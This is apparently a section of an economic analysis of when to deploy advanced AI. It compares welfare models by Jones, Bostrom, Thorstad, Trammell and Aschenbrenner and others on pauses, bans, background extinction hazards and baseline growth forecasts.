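Jones's planner falls between Bostrom's two papers in how much weight it gives future people. They count, but in the reference case each year gets about 2% less weight than the one before.

Even people alive today would disagree about the best launch date. If risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's rule gives a wait of about four months for someone with a life expectancy of 10 more years and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch. He argues that a policy giving priority to the worst off would therefore launch AI sooner.

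The short waits also depend on people caring very little about future generations. A commenter on Bostrom's paper recalculated the timing table for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait increases from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Every launch date in the table is delayed by at least four years. The method is crude because it fixes the size of the sacrifice regardless of how much good it does, and where safety never improves, the sacrifice is wasted. But the result suggests that even modest concern for future generations would rule out most immediate launches.

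Many people probably do have such a concern. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that adding up years of life misses both. Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He added that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible mixed view of ethics. His point about parents is fair, but it does not address the wish for humanity to continue.

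### Ten years' delay in the reference case

Jones did not publish results for a delay. The figures in this part are new arithmetic that applies his formulas to one.

In the reference case, safe AI now is worth 341.7 years of today's consumption per person, and never deploying it gives up 16.7 of them, or 4.9%. Suppose instead that consumption grows by 2% a year until AI arrives after T years, and by 10% a year from then on. The delay gives up only part of the 16.7, namely

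16.7 × (1 − e^(−0.04T)).

The 0.04 is the effective discount rate of 2% plus ordinary growth of 2%. Each year of waiting removes about 4% of the remaining benefit, because the planner gives later years less weight and people are getting richer anyway. After ten years, the loss is a third of the benefit, which equals 5.5 years of consumption, or 1.6% of the value of safe AI now.

The table repeats the calculation for other delays, and for AI that also halves the death rate. It also shows how much a delay would have to reduce a 4% risk of extinction from AI to be worthwhile.

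| Delay | Value given up, growth only | A 4% risk must fall below | Value given up, AI also halves mortality | A 4% risk must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| 5 years | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 years | 1.6% | 2.9% | 5.8% | No cut is enough |
| 20 years | 2.7% | 1.9% | 10.4% | No cut is enough |
| 50 years | 4.2% | No cut is enough | 19.2% | No cut is enough |
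| Never | 4.9% | Not applicable | 29.0% | Not applicable |

The 2.9% threshold comes from comparing immediate deployment with a ten-year wait. Immediate deployment at a 4% risk is worth 0.96 × 341.7 = 328. A planner who waits ten years gets 55.2 from those years with certainty, and a further 281 from the time afterwards if AI does not cause extinction. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of avoiding extinction is above 97.1%, which means a risk below 2.9%. The risk would fall that far in ten years if safety work reduced it by a little over 3% each year.

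If AI also halves mortality, a ten-year delay causes a 5.8% loss, which is more than the entire 4% risk, so the wait would not be worthwhile even if it made the launch perfectly safe. The case for a long pause is therefore much weaker if AI would quickly save lives as well as make people richer.

Using the go/no-go figure to judge a ten-year pause would overstate the loss from the pause by a factor of three in the growth-only case and five when AI halves mortality. The same calculation for Bostrom's living population gives a loss of 21% for a ten-year delay and 97% for never developing AI.

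### Houlden's six-month and longer pauses

Houlden tested a pause in the version of Jones's simple model that has ordinary growth. While AI runs, the economy grows by 30% a year and humanity faces a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A six-month pause, during which the economy grows by 2% a year, lowers that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In every case, society then chooses to run the safer AI for longer than it would have run AI without the pause.

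Houlden found that the pause raised welfare only when the curvature of utility was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. When these conditions did not hold, it lowered welfare by about 0.4% because it delayed the benefits of fast growth.

Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27%. He originally concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low.

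In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind these results. The code had settled on local optima, meaning pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not necessarily the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in cases where the original results had none, so the original conclusion was probably too strict. The correction concerned the choice of pause length, and Houlden did not report an error in the six-month results.

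His model and Bostrom's both assume that AI gets safer over time. Houlden warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer without investment in safety research. If nobody did that research, a pause would have all the drawbacks in these models and few of the benefits.

### Pauses that become permanent

These calculations of the loss from a ten-year pause assume that the pause ends after ten years. Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could turn into "a de facto permaban", either formally or through repeated extensions. He compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. It could happen even if everyone's preferences are consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few decades, and by then their successors will have the same preference.

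In Jones's model, people grow richer during a pause, so they have less to gain from AI when the pause ends. In the reference case, the highest extinction risk at which a planner would accept AI falls from 4.9% today to just under 4% after ten years. A planner who faced a constant 4% risk would therefore accept AI now but refuse it a decade later.

Bostrom's basic timing model does not drift like this, because it gives a level of risk at which to launch, and each year of waiting brings the world closer to that level as long as safety improves. One commenter had feared that if the model gave a three-year delay today, it would give another three years whenever anyone ran it again.

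The danger that a pause becomes permanent matters more in some models than in others. In Bostrom's example of a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the 9.4-year wait raises life expectancy from 700 years to 910, but launching at once is better if there is more than about a 24% chance that the pause never ends. With a starting risk of 20%, the recommended pause of eight months adds less than one year to life expectancy, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanence is enough to cancel the gain. The reference case is far less sensitive: with a 20% chance that the ten-year pause becomes permanent, the 4% risk has to fall below 2.6%, instead of 2.9%, to justify the pause.

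There are several replies to the objection. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and that the risk of one is greater when a single dominant actor or an international body controls the timing. A pause by one leading developer is likely to end because its rivals will catch up. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. One of his commenters argued that a realistic global pause would have no fixed length, and would end once there was a consensus that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking.

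The last reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because a rule that requires worldwide agreement before AI development can resume gives every reluctant government a veto, which could make a pause permanent.

### Bans that end

Treating a ban as permanent is also a problem, because countries might cheat or developers might move to places that never signed. Bostrom also points out that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a ban, AI could advance in a sudden and more dangerous leap when the ban ends. In the extreme case, consumer hardware might become powerful enough to run superintelligence, and no government could then control it.

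A commenter replied that these describe a failed pause. The commenter argued that a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and that large data centres are no harder to control than nuclear material. Control seems more plausible for data centres, which are difficult to hide, than for algorithms, which a small group can work on in private.

Bostrom expects that a loosely enforced agreement to delay AI would push development into secret programmes and uncooperative states. Tight enforcement would prevent this, but it would also make the delay more likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere.

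If a ban might lapse, the baseline has to include what happens afterwards. Suppose in the reference case a ban has a 5% chance of ending each year, so it lasts 20 years on average, and society deploys AI as soon as it ends. If AI is perfectly safe by then, the baseline includes most of its benefits and none of its danger, and the cutoff for deploying AI today falls from 4.9% to 2.2%. If AI still carries a 10% risk of extinction when the ban ends, and nobody can stop its deployment, the cutoff rises to 9.3%, because rejecting AI today no longer keeps people safe from it.

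## How other extinction risks limit the value of the future

Jones, Houlden, and Growiec and Prettner all leave the background extinction hazard (μ) out of their baselines, so in their models a world without AI lasts forever. Adding a small hazard changes little if the planner discounts the future by a few percent a year, because distant centuries already count for very little. It matters far more if the planner discounts lightly or not at all, or expects AI to protect people from other dangers.

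### A finite expected future

With a constant extinction hazard of μ per year, humanity can expect to last 1/μ years, which is 1,000 years at 0.1% a year and 10,000 at 0.01%. An expected future of 100 million years, long enough to make a century's delay seem minor, requires a hazard of one in 100 million a year.

If every year has wellbeing q, the undiscounted future is worth q/μ, which is finite however good each year is. Halving the hazard μ adds as much value as permanently doubling everyone's wellbeing.

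If wellbeing grows without a ceiling, the total value of the future is finite only if wellbeing's growth rate is lower than the hazard rate and the discount rate combined. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, where the future has infinite value, wellbeing eventually grew by about 0.53% a year and the planner discounted at 0.2%, so a background hazard above about 0.33% a year would have made the value finite. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling and any constant hazard is enough to make the value finite.

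For a planner who discounts the future, μ adds to the effective discount rate. In the reference case, a hazard of 0.1% raises that rate from 2% to 2.1% and lowers the baseline's value from 325 years of consumption to 309.

### What a safer century is worth

It seems natural that the higher the risk of extinction, the more it is worth to reduce it. David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) challenges this with a simple model that he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century has the same value w and the same probability p of extinction. Counting only the centuries that humanity survives, the future is worth

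w(1 − p) + w(1 − p)² + … = w(1 − p)/p.

At a risk of 20% per century, that comes to four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it comes to 999.

Suppose people can remove a fraction f of this century's extinction risk but cannot change the risk in later centuries. Calculating the value of this reduction takes three steps.

1. The risk falls from p to (1 − f)p, so the chance of surviving this century rises by fp.
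2. Surviving gives people this century, worth w, and the future after it, worth w(1 − p)/p. Together these are worth w/p.
3. The gain is fp × w/p = fw.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it completely is worth only one century. When risk is higher, there is more to remove, but the expected future after this century is shorter in the same proportion.

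The case for reducing extinction risk looks even weaker under pessimism about that risk if the reduction is measured in percentage points. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.5% of a century when it is 20%.

Thorstad also tried more generous assumptions. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 50 present centuries at a risk of 0.2%, but only half a century at 20%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, it is worth about 50,000 and 4.5 present centuries, respectively. Even removing a tenth of the risk from every future century at once is worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20%.

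Exponential growth could make the future infinitely valuable again, but he thinks nobody should extrapolate such growth indefinitely. At 2.1% a year, income per person would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

The same reasoning applies to extinction caused by AI. If other dangers would kill everyone within a few centuries anyway, humanity would lose only those centuries in an AI catastrophe. This greatly weakens the argument based on the vast number of future lives, though it doesn't make the catastrophe acceptable, since billions of people would still die.

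### A time of perils

Many people who believe the risk is high expect it to fall eventually. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", in which they can destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control their technology. If humanity gets through such a period, it may be safe for a very long time, which would make getting through worth much more than one more century of survival.

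Thorstad modelled this as N dangerous centuries followed by a permanently lower risk. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

fw[1 − (1 − p)^N] + fp(1 − p)^(N−1) × value of the safe future.

The first part is the value gained during the dangerous centuries, which is at most fw. The rest is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of safety. His results are given in multiples of the present century's value, and they assume that a tenth of this century's risk is removed and that the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

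| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The paper's text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but that figure belongs to 0.01%. The formula confirms the table.)

The time of perils therefore has to be short, and the risk afterwards has to be very low. If the time of perils lasts 50 centuries, humanity is unlikely to survive it, whatever people do now.

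Thorstad objects that such a large fall in risk needs an argument. Pessimists usually say that risk is high because new technology has given people more power to destroy themselves. Future technology will probably be more powerful still, which suggests that the risk will rise.

He considers several reasons to expect the risk to fall and finds them too weak. Humanity may become wiser or more united, but some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a united world would have at most about 20 times as much at stake as they do. He thinks the required fall in risk is far larger than that could explain. People may also settle other planets, which would protect them from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but pessimists worry mainly about engineered pandemics and hostile AI, which could probably reach a colony on Mars.

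He leaves aside the possibility that AI would end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This possibility matters most for the counterfactual baseline, because if risk would fall only with AI, the safe future counts as a benefit of AI rather than as part of the baseline.

### Standing still and moving on

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the economic argument that risk will fall. They distinguish two kinds of risk. *State risk* comes from remaining in a world with dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons. *Transition risk* comes from introducing new technology, for example through an experiment that might go catastrophically wrong.

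State risk is the danger people face for as long as they stay at a given level of technology. If technology advances twice as fast, they spend half as long at each level and face half the total risk there. This is true even when each new level is more dangerous than the last, because the more dangerous periods come sooner but are also shorter.

Stopping is then the worst choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly extinction risk might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If this happened enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

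The total transition risk in reaching a given level of development depends on how quickly the yearly risk rises with the pace of development. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk, the total stays the same. Jones's models of AI have this property. If the yearly risk more than doubles, perhaps because people have less time to check each step, slower development lowers the total risk.

Suppose a stretch of development takes 50 years at normal speed, and each type of risk comes to about 5% over that time. The table gives the chance of extinction at other speeds.

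| Speed | State risk only | Transition risk proportional to speed | Transition risk rising with the square of speed | State risk plus the squared transition risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent stop | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Half | 9.5% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 11.8% |
| Normal | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| Double | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 11.8% |

In the last column, moving either faster or slower than normal increases the danger. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner express this as a growth rate that minimises risk, and conclude that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Faster development makes people both richer and safer until growth reaches that rate, after which they have to choose between wealth and safety.

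If transition risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, growth can be too fast as well as too slow. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the paper, quotes a passage from it that allows for this case, but goes too far in concluding that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture that cites a 2026 version of the paper, concludes more cautiously that faster growth can raise or reduce the risk, depending on how it affects protection.

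The argument is also weaker against an AI pause than against stopping all technology, because a pause in AI need not delay vaccines or disease monitoring. Even a complete freeze would do limited harm if it were temporary. At a state risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year freeze would add about one percentage point to the total risk, so it would improve the odds of survival if it reduced the danger from AI by a little more than that.

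### Whether wealth buys safety

Getting through a dangerous period faster only helps if a safer one follows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth itself brings about the safer period, because richer people will give up more consumption for safety, through spending or bans on dangerous technology. In their account, risk first rises and then falls as the economy grows, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve and often apply to pollution.

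In a model published in December 2024, technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, but a planner can reduce the danger by sacrificing consumption. At first, the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rises. Later, the planner gives up a growing share of what the economy could produce, and the hazard falls towards zero.

Long-term survival is possible in that model only if γ is above 1. With a lower γ, extra consumption stays so attractive that the planner never reduces the hazard fast enough. So a high γ weakens the case for AI both by limiting what people gain from the growth AI brings and by making the world without AI safer, leaving less risk for AI to reduce.

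Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with γ = 1.5, growth and discounting of 2% a year, and a hazard of about 0.1% a year today. The hazard rises for about 25 more years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving for the long term. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. With these values, their long-run formula implies that the hazard falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The time of perils is therefore much longer than the two centuries in the most favourable column of Thorstad's table.

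Thorstad had criticised an earlier version, by Aschenbrenner alone, for treating consumption as the source of danger, when pessimists mostly fear technology. He also doubted that moving workers into safety would always help. For instance, full protection from asteroids requires technology to deflect them, which could also send one towards Earth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, in which the hazard depends on the level of technology, withstands his criticism.

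His other objection is harder to answer because it concerns the planner. Real governments may spend far less on safety than the ideal amount. A country that makes everyone safer pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the spending to others. The Australian Treasury lecture adds that companies can profit from dangerous capabilities, while much of the benefit of defensive work goes to rivals and future generations.

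Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result. In their example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival falls from a positive number to zero. Their model makes a declining hazard plausible, but a modeller who builds one into the baseline also assumes fairly good government for centuries.

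### How long to wait for safer AI

Damon Binder's 2021 timing model sets state risk against the transition risk from AI. Its planner cares only about whether humanity survives to a good future, and safely deployed AI ends every other extinction risk. If AI would cause extinction with probability δ when deployed after t years, the chance of success is

e^(−μt) × (1 − δ).

The first factor shrinks by μ each year as background risk accumulates, while the second grows as safety research lowers δ. As Bostrom summarises it, waiting is worthwhile until the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

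"Safety" here has to mean 1 − δ, the chance that deployment does not cause extinction. If δ fell by 10% every year, a planner who waited for that rate of decline to drop to 0.1% would wait forever. But as δ gets smaller, each 10% cut adds less to the chance of success.

If δ falls at a continuous yearly rate s, the planner should deploy once it reaches

μ ÷ (μ + s).

With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and AI risk that falls by 10% a year, the threshold for launch is an AI risk of 0.94%. Starting from an AI risk of 20%, reaching it takes 29 years, and waiting raises the chance of success from 80% to about 96%. Bostrom's rule for people now alive has the same form but allows launch at an AI risk of 19% for the same rate of safety progress, because individuals face a much higher annual risk of death than civilisations.

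Binder's model also implies that if the background hazard never falls below some positive level, society should eventually deploy AI, however dangerous it remains. Extinction is certain without AI in that case, so even a 90% chance of disaster is better than waiting forever.

This conclusion fails if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough, even if it never reaches zero. Suppose the 65% chance of survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration described a world without AI. A planner who cared only about survival would then refuse AI permanently if its risk could never fall below 35%.

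Governments may also consider the risk of their own destruction rather than humanity's. Under the same rule, a government that put that risk at 1% a year would deploy AI at a risk of almost 9%. Safety research that lowered the AI risk from 15% to 5% might therefore persuade it to deploy immediately, when everyone else would be better off waiting. Without the research, it would have deployed five years later anyway, at a risk of about 9%, so the research does harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have prevented that later deployment.

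### Does AI remove the hazard?

Binder assumes that safe AI ends all other extinction risk. Assuming instead that safe AI leaves this risk unchanged can reverse the result.

Let μ0 be the yearly extinction hazard without AI and μ1 the hazard after a successful deployment. With no discounting and equal wellbeing every year, the two futures are worth q/μ0 and q/μ1. The risk cutoff is therefore

δ* = 1 − μ1/μ0.

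If AI leaves the hazard of extinction from other causes unchanged, the highest acceptable risk of extinction from AI is zero. It is 50% if AI halves the hazard and 90% if AI cuts it to a tenth. If AI removes the hazard completely, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Bostrom's go/no-go formula for individuals has the same structure, with death rates in place of extinction hazards.

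Only the ratio matters, so a fall from 1% to 0.1% has the same effect as a fall from 0.01% to 0.001%. A planner who does not discount can therefore reach a very high cutoff while believing the world is already quite safe.

With discounting, the level of the hazard matters again. The table shows the effect of adding a background hazard to the reference case, where AI also raises growth to 10%. Without a background hazard, the cutoff is 4.9%.

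| Yearly hazard without AI | AI doubles it | AI leaves it unchanged | AI halves it | AI removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.4% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| 1% | Never deploy | 5.5% | 21.6% | 37.6% |

The column where AI leaves the hazard unchanged is consistent with Growiec and Prettner's claim that a small constant hazard would not change their results qualitatively. Even a hazard of 1% a year, which would give humanity an expected future of a century, raises the cutoff by little more than half a percentage point. The other columns show that adding the same hazard to both futures is a weak test, because the results can depend heavily on whether AI changes the hazard. If AI doubled a hazard of 0.1% a year, the added risk would cancel nearly all the benefit of faster growth.

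The difference is far larger for a patient planner. If the effective discount rate in the reference case were zero and the hazard 0.1%, the cutoff would be about 0.5% if AI did not change the hazard and 50% if AI halved it. The extra growth hardly matters to this planner, who can wait for ordinary growth.

AI could plausibly raise or lower the hazard from other extinction risks. Bostrom suggests that aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. He also warns that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make such weapons, or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to start a major war. Under EPA's rule, baseline conditions should carry over unless the policy changes them, so an unchanged hazard is the natural starting point. A modeller who assumes that AI removes the hazard needs an argument for it, just as Thorstad demands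 one from people who expect the hazard to fall without AI.

The two assumptions also interact. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year and AI would immediately reduce it to 0.001%. If the hazard would stay at 0.1% forever without AI, the undiscounted cutoff is 99%. If it would fall to 0.001% after 200 years even without AI, the cutoff is only 18%, roughly the chance of extinction during those 200 years.

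## Growth records and long-run forecasts

Jones sets baseline growth at 2% a year because the United States has grown at about that pace for 150 years. Recent projections for rich countries are closer to 1.5% per person, and some already include a contribution from AI. In the reference case, replacing 2% with 1.5% raises the risk cutoff from 4.9% to 5.9%.

### What the growth rate does to the cutoff

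The table varies baseline growth in Jones's richer model and holds everything else fixed, including AI growth of 10%. The middle column is the reference case.

| Baseline growth | Cutoff, γ = 1.01 | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 40% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 3% | 31% | 3.4% | 1.2% |

Higher baseline growth reduces what AI adds and so lowers the cutoff, with the largest proportional effect when curvature is high. With γ = 3, the cutoff at zero baseline growth is almost six times the cutoff at 3%, compared with less than one and a half times when γ is near 1.

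Lowering the assumed rate of growth without AI changes the cutoff more than raising it by the same amount. At γ = 2, a drop in growth from 2% to 1% adds 2.4 percentage points to the cutoff, while a rise from 2% to 3% removes 1.5. A modeller who is unsure about growth therefore can't just use the average rate. If growth without AI is equally likely to be 1% or 3% forever, the cutoff is 5.4%, half a point higher than if growth is certain to be 2%.

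Growth over the next few decades matters much more to this planner than growth in distant centuries. In the reference case, each year's contribution to the shortfall below the ceiling is about 4% smaller than the last. The first 25 years account for 63% of the total shortfall and the first 75 years for 95%. A forecast that runs to 2100 therefore covers nearly all of it, and even a ten-year budget forecast covers a third.

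### A century and a half of growth

According to Jones, US output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, an average of 1.9% a year. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) assembled output per person for 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*. The table gives their average yearly growth rates. Its last column shows the cutoff in the reference case if US growth in that period continued forever.

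| Period | United States | OECD countries | Other countries | All | Cutoff at the US rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1930 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| 1931–1960 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| 1961–1990 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| 1991–2017 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 5.9% |

(The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries.)

The often-cited 2% growth rate is an average of two faster periods and two slower ones. A baseline set in 1990 from the previous 30 years would have been 2.5%, which was one percentage point too high for the next 27 years.

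The world average looks steadier, at about 2% in each period since 1931, but its sources have changed. Rich countries grew faster than the rest from 1961 to 1990. Since then they have slowed to half their earlier pace, and poorer countries, China above all, have made up the difference. Part of poorer countries' growth comes from adopting methods that already exist elsewhere, which gets harder as a country catches up. The early figures for poorer countries also rest on limited data, which cover no more than 52 countries in any year before 1950.

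Economists disagree about why rich countries slowed down. Guillemette (2025), in *OECD global long-run economic scenarios*, lists slower technological progress, weak investment, ageing, fewer new firms displacing old ones, and a shift towards services in which productivity rises slowly. He also mentions measurement problems, which would imply a higher baseline. If the statistics miss some of the improvement in people's lives, true growth has been higher than 1.5%, and the cutoff should be lower than 5.9%.

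All these figures measure output, while the welfare models use consumption. The two grow at the same rate only if people consume a constant share of output. A constant share is a reasonable approximation over a century, and the error is probably small compared with the uncertainty about growth.

### Forecasting a century from the record

Müller and colleagues built the most thorough statistical forecast from these data. They designed it for climate economics, where researchers also have to guess how rich the world will be in 2100. The method has four steps.

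1. They smooth each country's record, discarding ups and downs that last less than about 14 years. A full 118-year series shrinks to 17 numbers that describe its long-run shape.
2. They split each country's path into a global trend, which closely follows the OECD average, and the country's own gap from that trend.
3. They let the growth rate of the global trend drift slowly over time, and let each country's gap close slowly on average. Half of a typical gap takes more than two centuries to disappear.
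4. They estimate the whole system jointly, so that the history of every country informs the forecast for each one, and then simulate the next 100 years many times.

The third and fourth steps prevent implausible forecasts. When the three economists forecast each country from its own history alone, they predicted that South Korea's output per person would be more than six times that of the United States within a century.

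The median forecast for the world is growth of 2.0% a year per person over the next 100 years, with a two-in-three chance that the rate lies between 1.1% and 3.0%. In the reference case, the cutoff is 7.0% at the low end of that range and 3.4% at the high end. For the United States, the range is 0.7% to 2.6%, and the corresponding cutoffs are 8.4% and 3.9%. The best statistical evidence therefore supports 2% as a central guess for the world, but it is also compatible with a cutoff nearly twice as high as Jones's.

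Even that range depends on an assumption about how far the underlying growth rate tends to drift from one generation to the next, and Müller and colleagues found that 118 years of data contain very little information about this. When they assumed 50% more drift, the range for the global trend widened from 0.9–2.7% to 0.5–2.9%. The median fell from 1.9% to 1.75%, because more drift makes the recent slowdown look more like a lasting change. With half as much drift, the range narrowed to 1.3–2.6%.

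They also checked the method against history by forecasting from 1977, 1987 and 1997 with only the data up to those dates. The 1977 forecasts were too optimistic about where countries would stand relative to the global trend, and about half the countries ended up in the bottom quarter of their predicted range. The later forecasts did reasonably well. Growth in the global trend was below the median forecast in all six tests. This is only weak evidence of a bias, because the test periods overlap and none of the results was far from the median, but it gives no reason to think 2% is too low.

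### Asking economists

Expert surveys are an alternative, since economists can account for things that have no precedent in the data. *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared expert forecasts of growth to 2100 with a statistical analysis of long-run trends. Both gave a much wider range than climate researchers had assumed.

The agreement between two such different methods suggests that the wide range is not a statistical quirk, and that a modeller who reports a single cutoff at 2% leaves out a good deal of real uncertainty. It is less clear how much of the extremes a modeller should include. *The Social Cost of Carbon*, a later project on the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, trimmed the tails of the Müller, Stock and Watson forecasts before using them and ran its own growth survey.

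Experts' central estimates may also be unreliable. Morikawa (2020) examined surveys from 2006 and 2007 in which Japanese economists forecast their country's growth over the next ten years. Most of the forecasts were too high. This was partly bad luck, because the global financial crisis fell within that decade, but a forecaster who assumes no bad luck will be too optimistic on average. One country and one decade can't establish a general bias. If experts do tend to overestimate growth, the true baseline is poorer than they expect and the cutoff is higher.

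### Official projections

The OECD updates its long-run scenarios every two to three years, and the 2025 edition is the first to run to 2100. In it, Guillemette projects that growth in world output per person will slow from about 2% a year now to 1.25% by 2050 and then stay roughly there. He projects an average of 1.5% up to 2050 for OECD countries and 2.6% for the large emerging economies. Slower population growth explains most of the decline in total output growth, but much less of the decline in growth per person.

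He bases his figures on the assumption that technology at the frontier improves by 1% a year, the average for advanced economies over roughly the past 30 years. Editions before 2019 used 1.5%. In his projections, other countries gradually catch up with the United States, faster if they have better governance, more open economies and more stable prices.

This choice of 30 years accounts for much of the difference from the statistical forecast. Müller and colleagues give OECD countries a median of 1.7% because their record also includes the post-war boom. Guillemette in effect treats the boom as over. Nobody yet knows which is right, but recent experience seems the safer guide for planning mostly concerned with the next few decades.

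A baseline growth rate that starts at 2% and falls steadily to 1.25% over 25 years gives a cutoff of 5.9% in the reference case, the same as a constant 1.5%. This result supports Growiec and Prettner's warning that their 1.75% might be too high.

The OECD baseline also includes damage from climate change, which Guillemette puts at nearly 9% of world output by 2100. In his high-damage scenario the loss is 36%, which by rough arithmetic would lower annual growth by another 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points and raise the cutoff to nearly 7%. The cutoff would rise by less if AI did nothing about the climate, because the future with AI would then have to include the same damage.

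The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects US economic output on the assumption that current laws stay in place. CBO (2026) expects total output to grow by 2.2% in 2026 and by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. It expects the population to grow by 0.3% a year (Fortune, 2026), so output per person would grow by about 1.5% a year. In CBO's 30-year projection, growth in total output averages 1.7% a year and ends at 1.5%, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation.

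The administration is far more optimistic. *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, forecasts total growth of 3.0% a year over the 11-year budget window. That would be 2.7% per person if population grows as CBO projects.

| Source | What it covers | Growth per person | Cutoff in the reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | United States, past 150 years | 2% | 4.9% |
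| Müller and colleagues | World, next 100 years | 2.0% (1.1–3.0%) | 4.9% (7.0–3.4%) |
| Müller and colleagues | United States, next 100 years | 0.7–2.6% | 8.4–3.9% |
| Guillemette | World, to 2100 | 2% falling to 1.25% | 5.9% |
| Guillemette | OECD countries, to 2050 | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| CBO | United States, 2027–2036 | About 1.5% | 5.9% |
| White House | United States, 11 years | About 2.7% | 3.8% |

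Several rows give 5.9%, but they are not independent, because OECD and CBO economists are both looking at the same decades of slow growth. Still, for rich countries, 1.5% now has better support than 2%.

### Taking AI out of the figures

None of these forecasters set out to describe a world without advanced AI. The OECD projection comes closest, because Guillemette builds productivity growth from frontier progress, catch-up, climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions, and a leftover term for recent momentum, with no separate component for AI. A little of the current AI boom could enter through the momentum term, which starts from estimates for 2026, but that term halves about every six years.

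CBO's forecast includes AI. CBO (2025) says it projects the labour force, capital and productivity, and AI enters through productivity. Its 2026 outlook lists wider use of generative AI among the forces affecting growth in later years. According to the AEI, a Washington think tank, AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in the forecast from 2026 to 2036. Over ten years, that makes output about 1% higher in 2036 than it would be without AI, which is the figure Fortune reports.

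Permanently removing the 0.1 points would lower growth per person to 1.4% and raise the cutoff from 5.9% to 6.2%. Whether a modeller should remove them depends on whether the world without advanced AI keeps the AI systems it already has. The correction is small today but will grow if forecasters come to expect AI to add more to growth.

The White House figure of 2.7% may need a larger correction because it may already include growth from AI. Fortune reported that the administration expects emerging technologies to help make up for a shrinking workforce. If the extra growth depends on AI, then 2.7% is the growth rate with AI, and the table's cutoff of 3.8% is too low.

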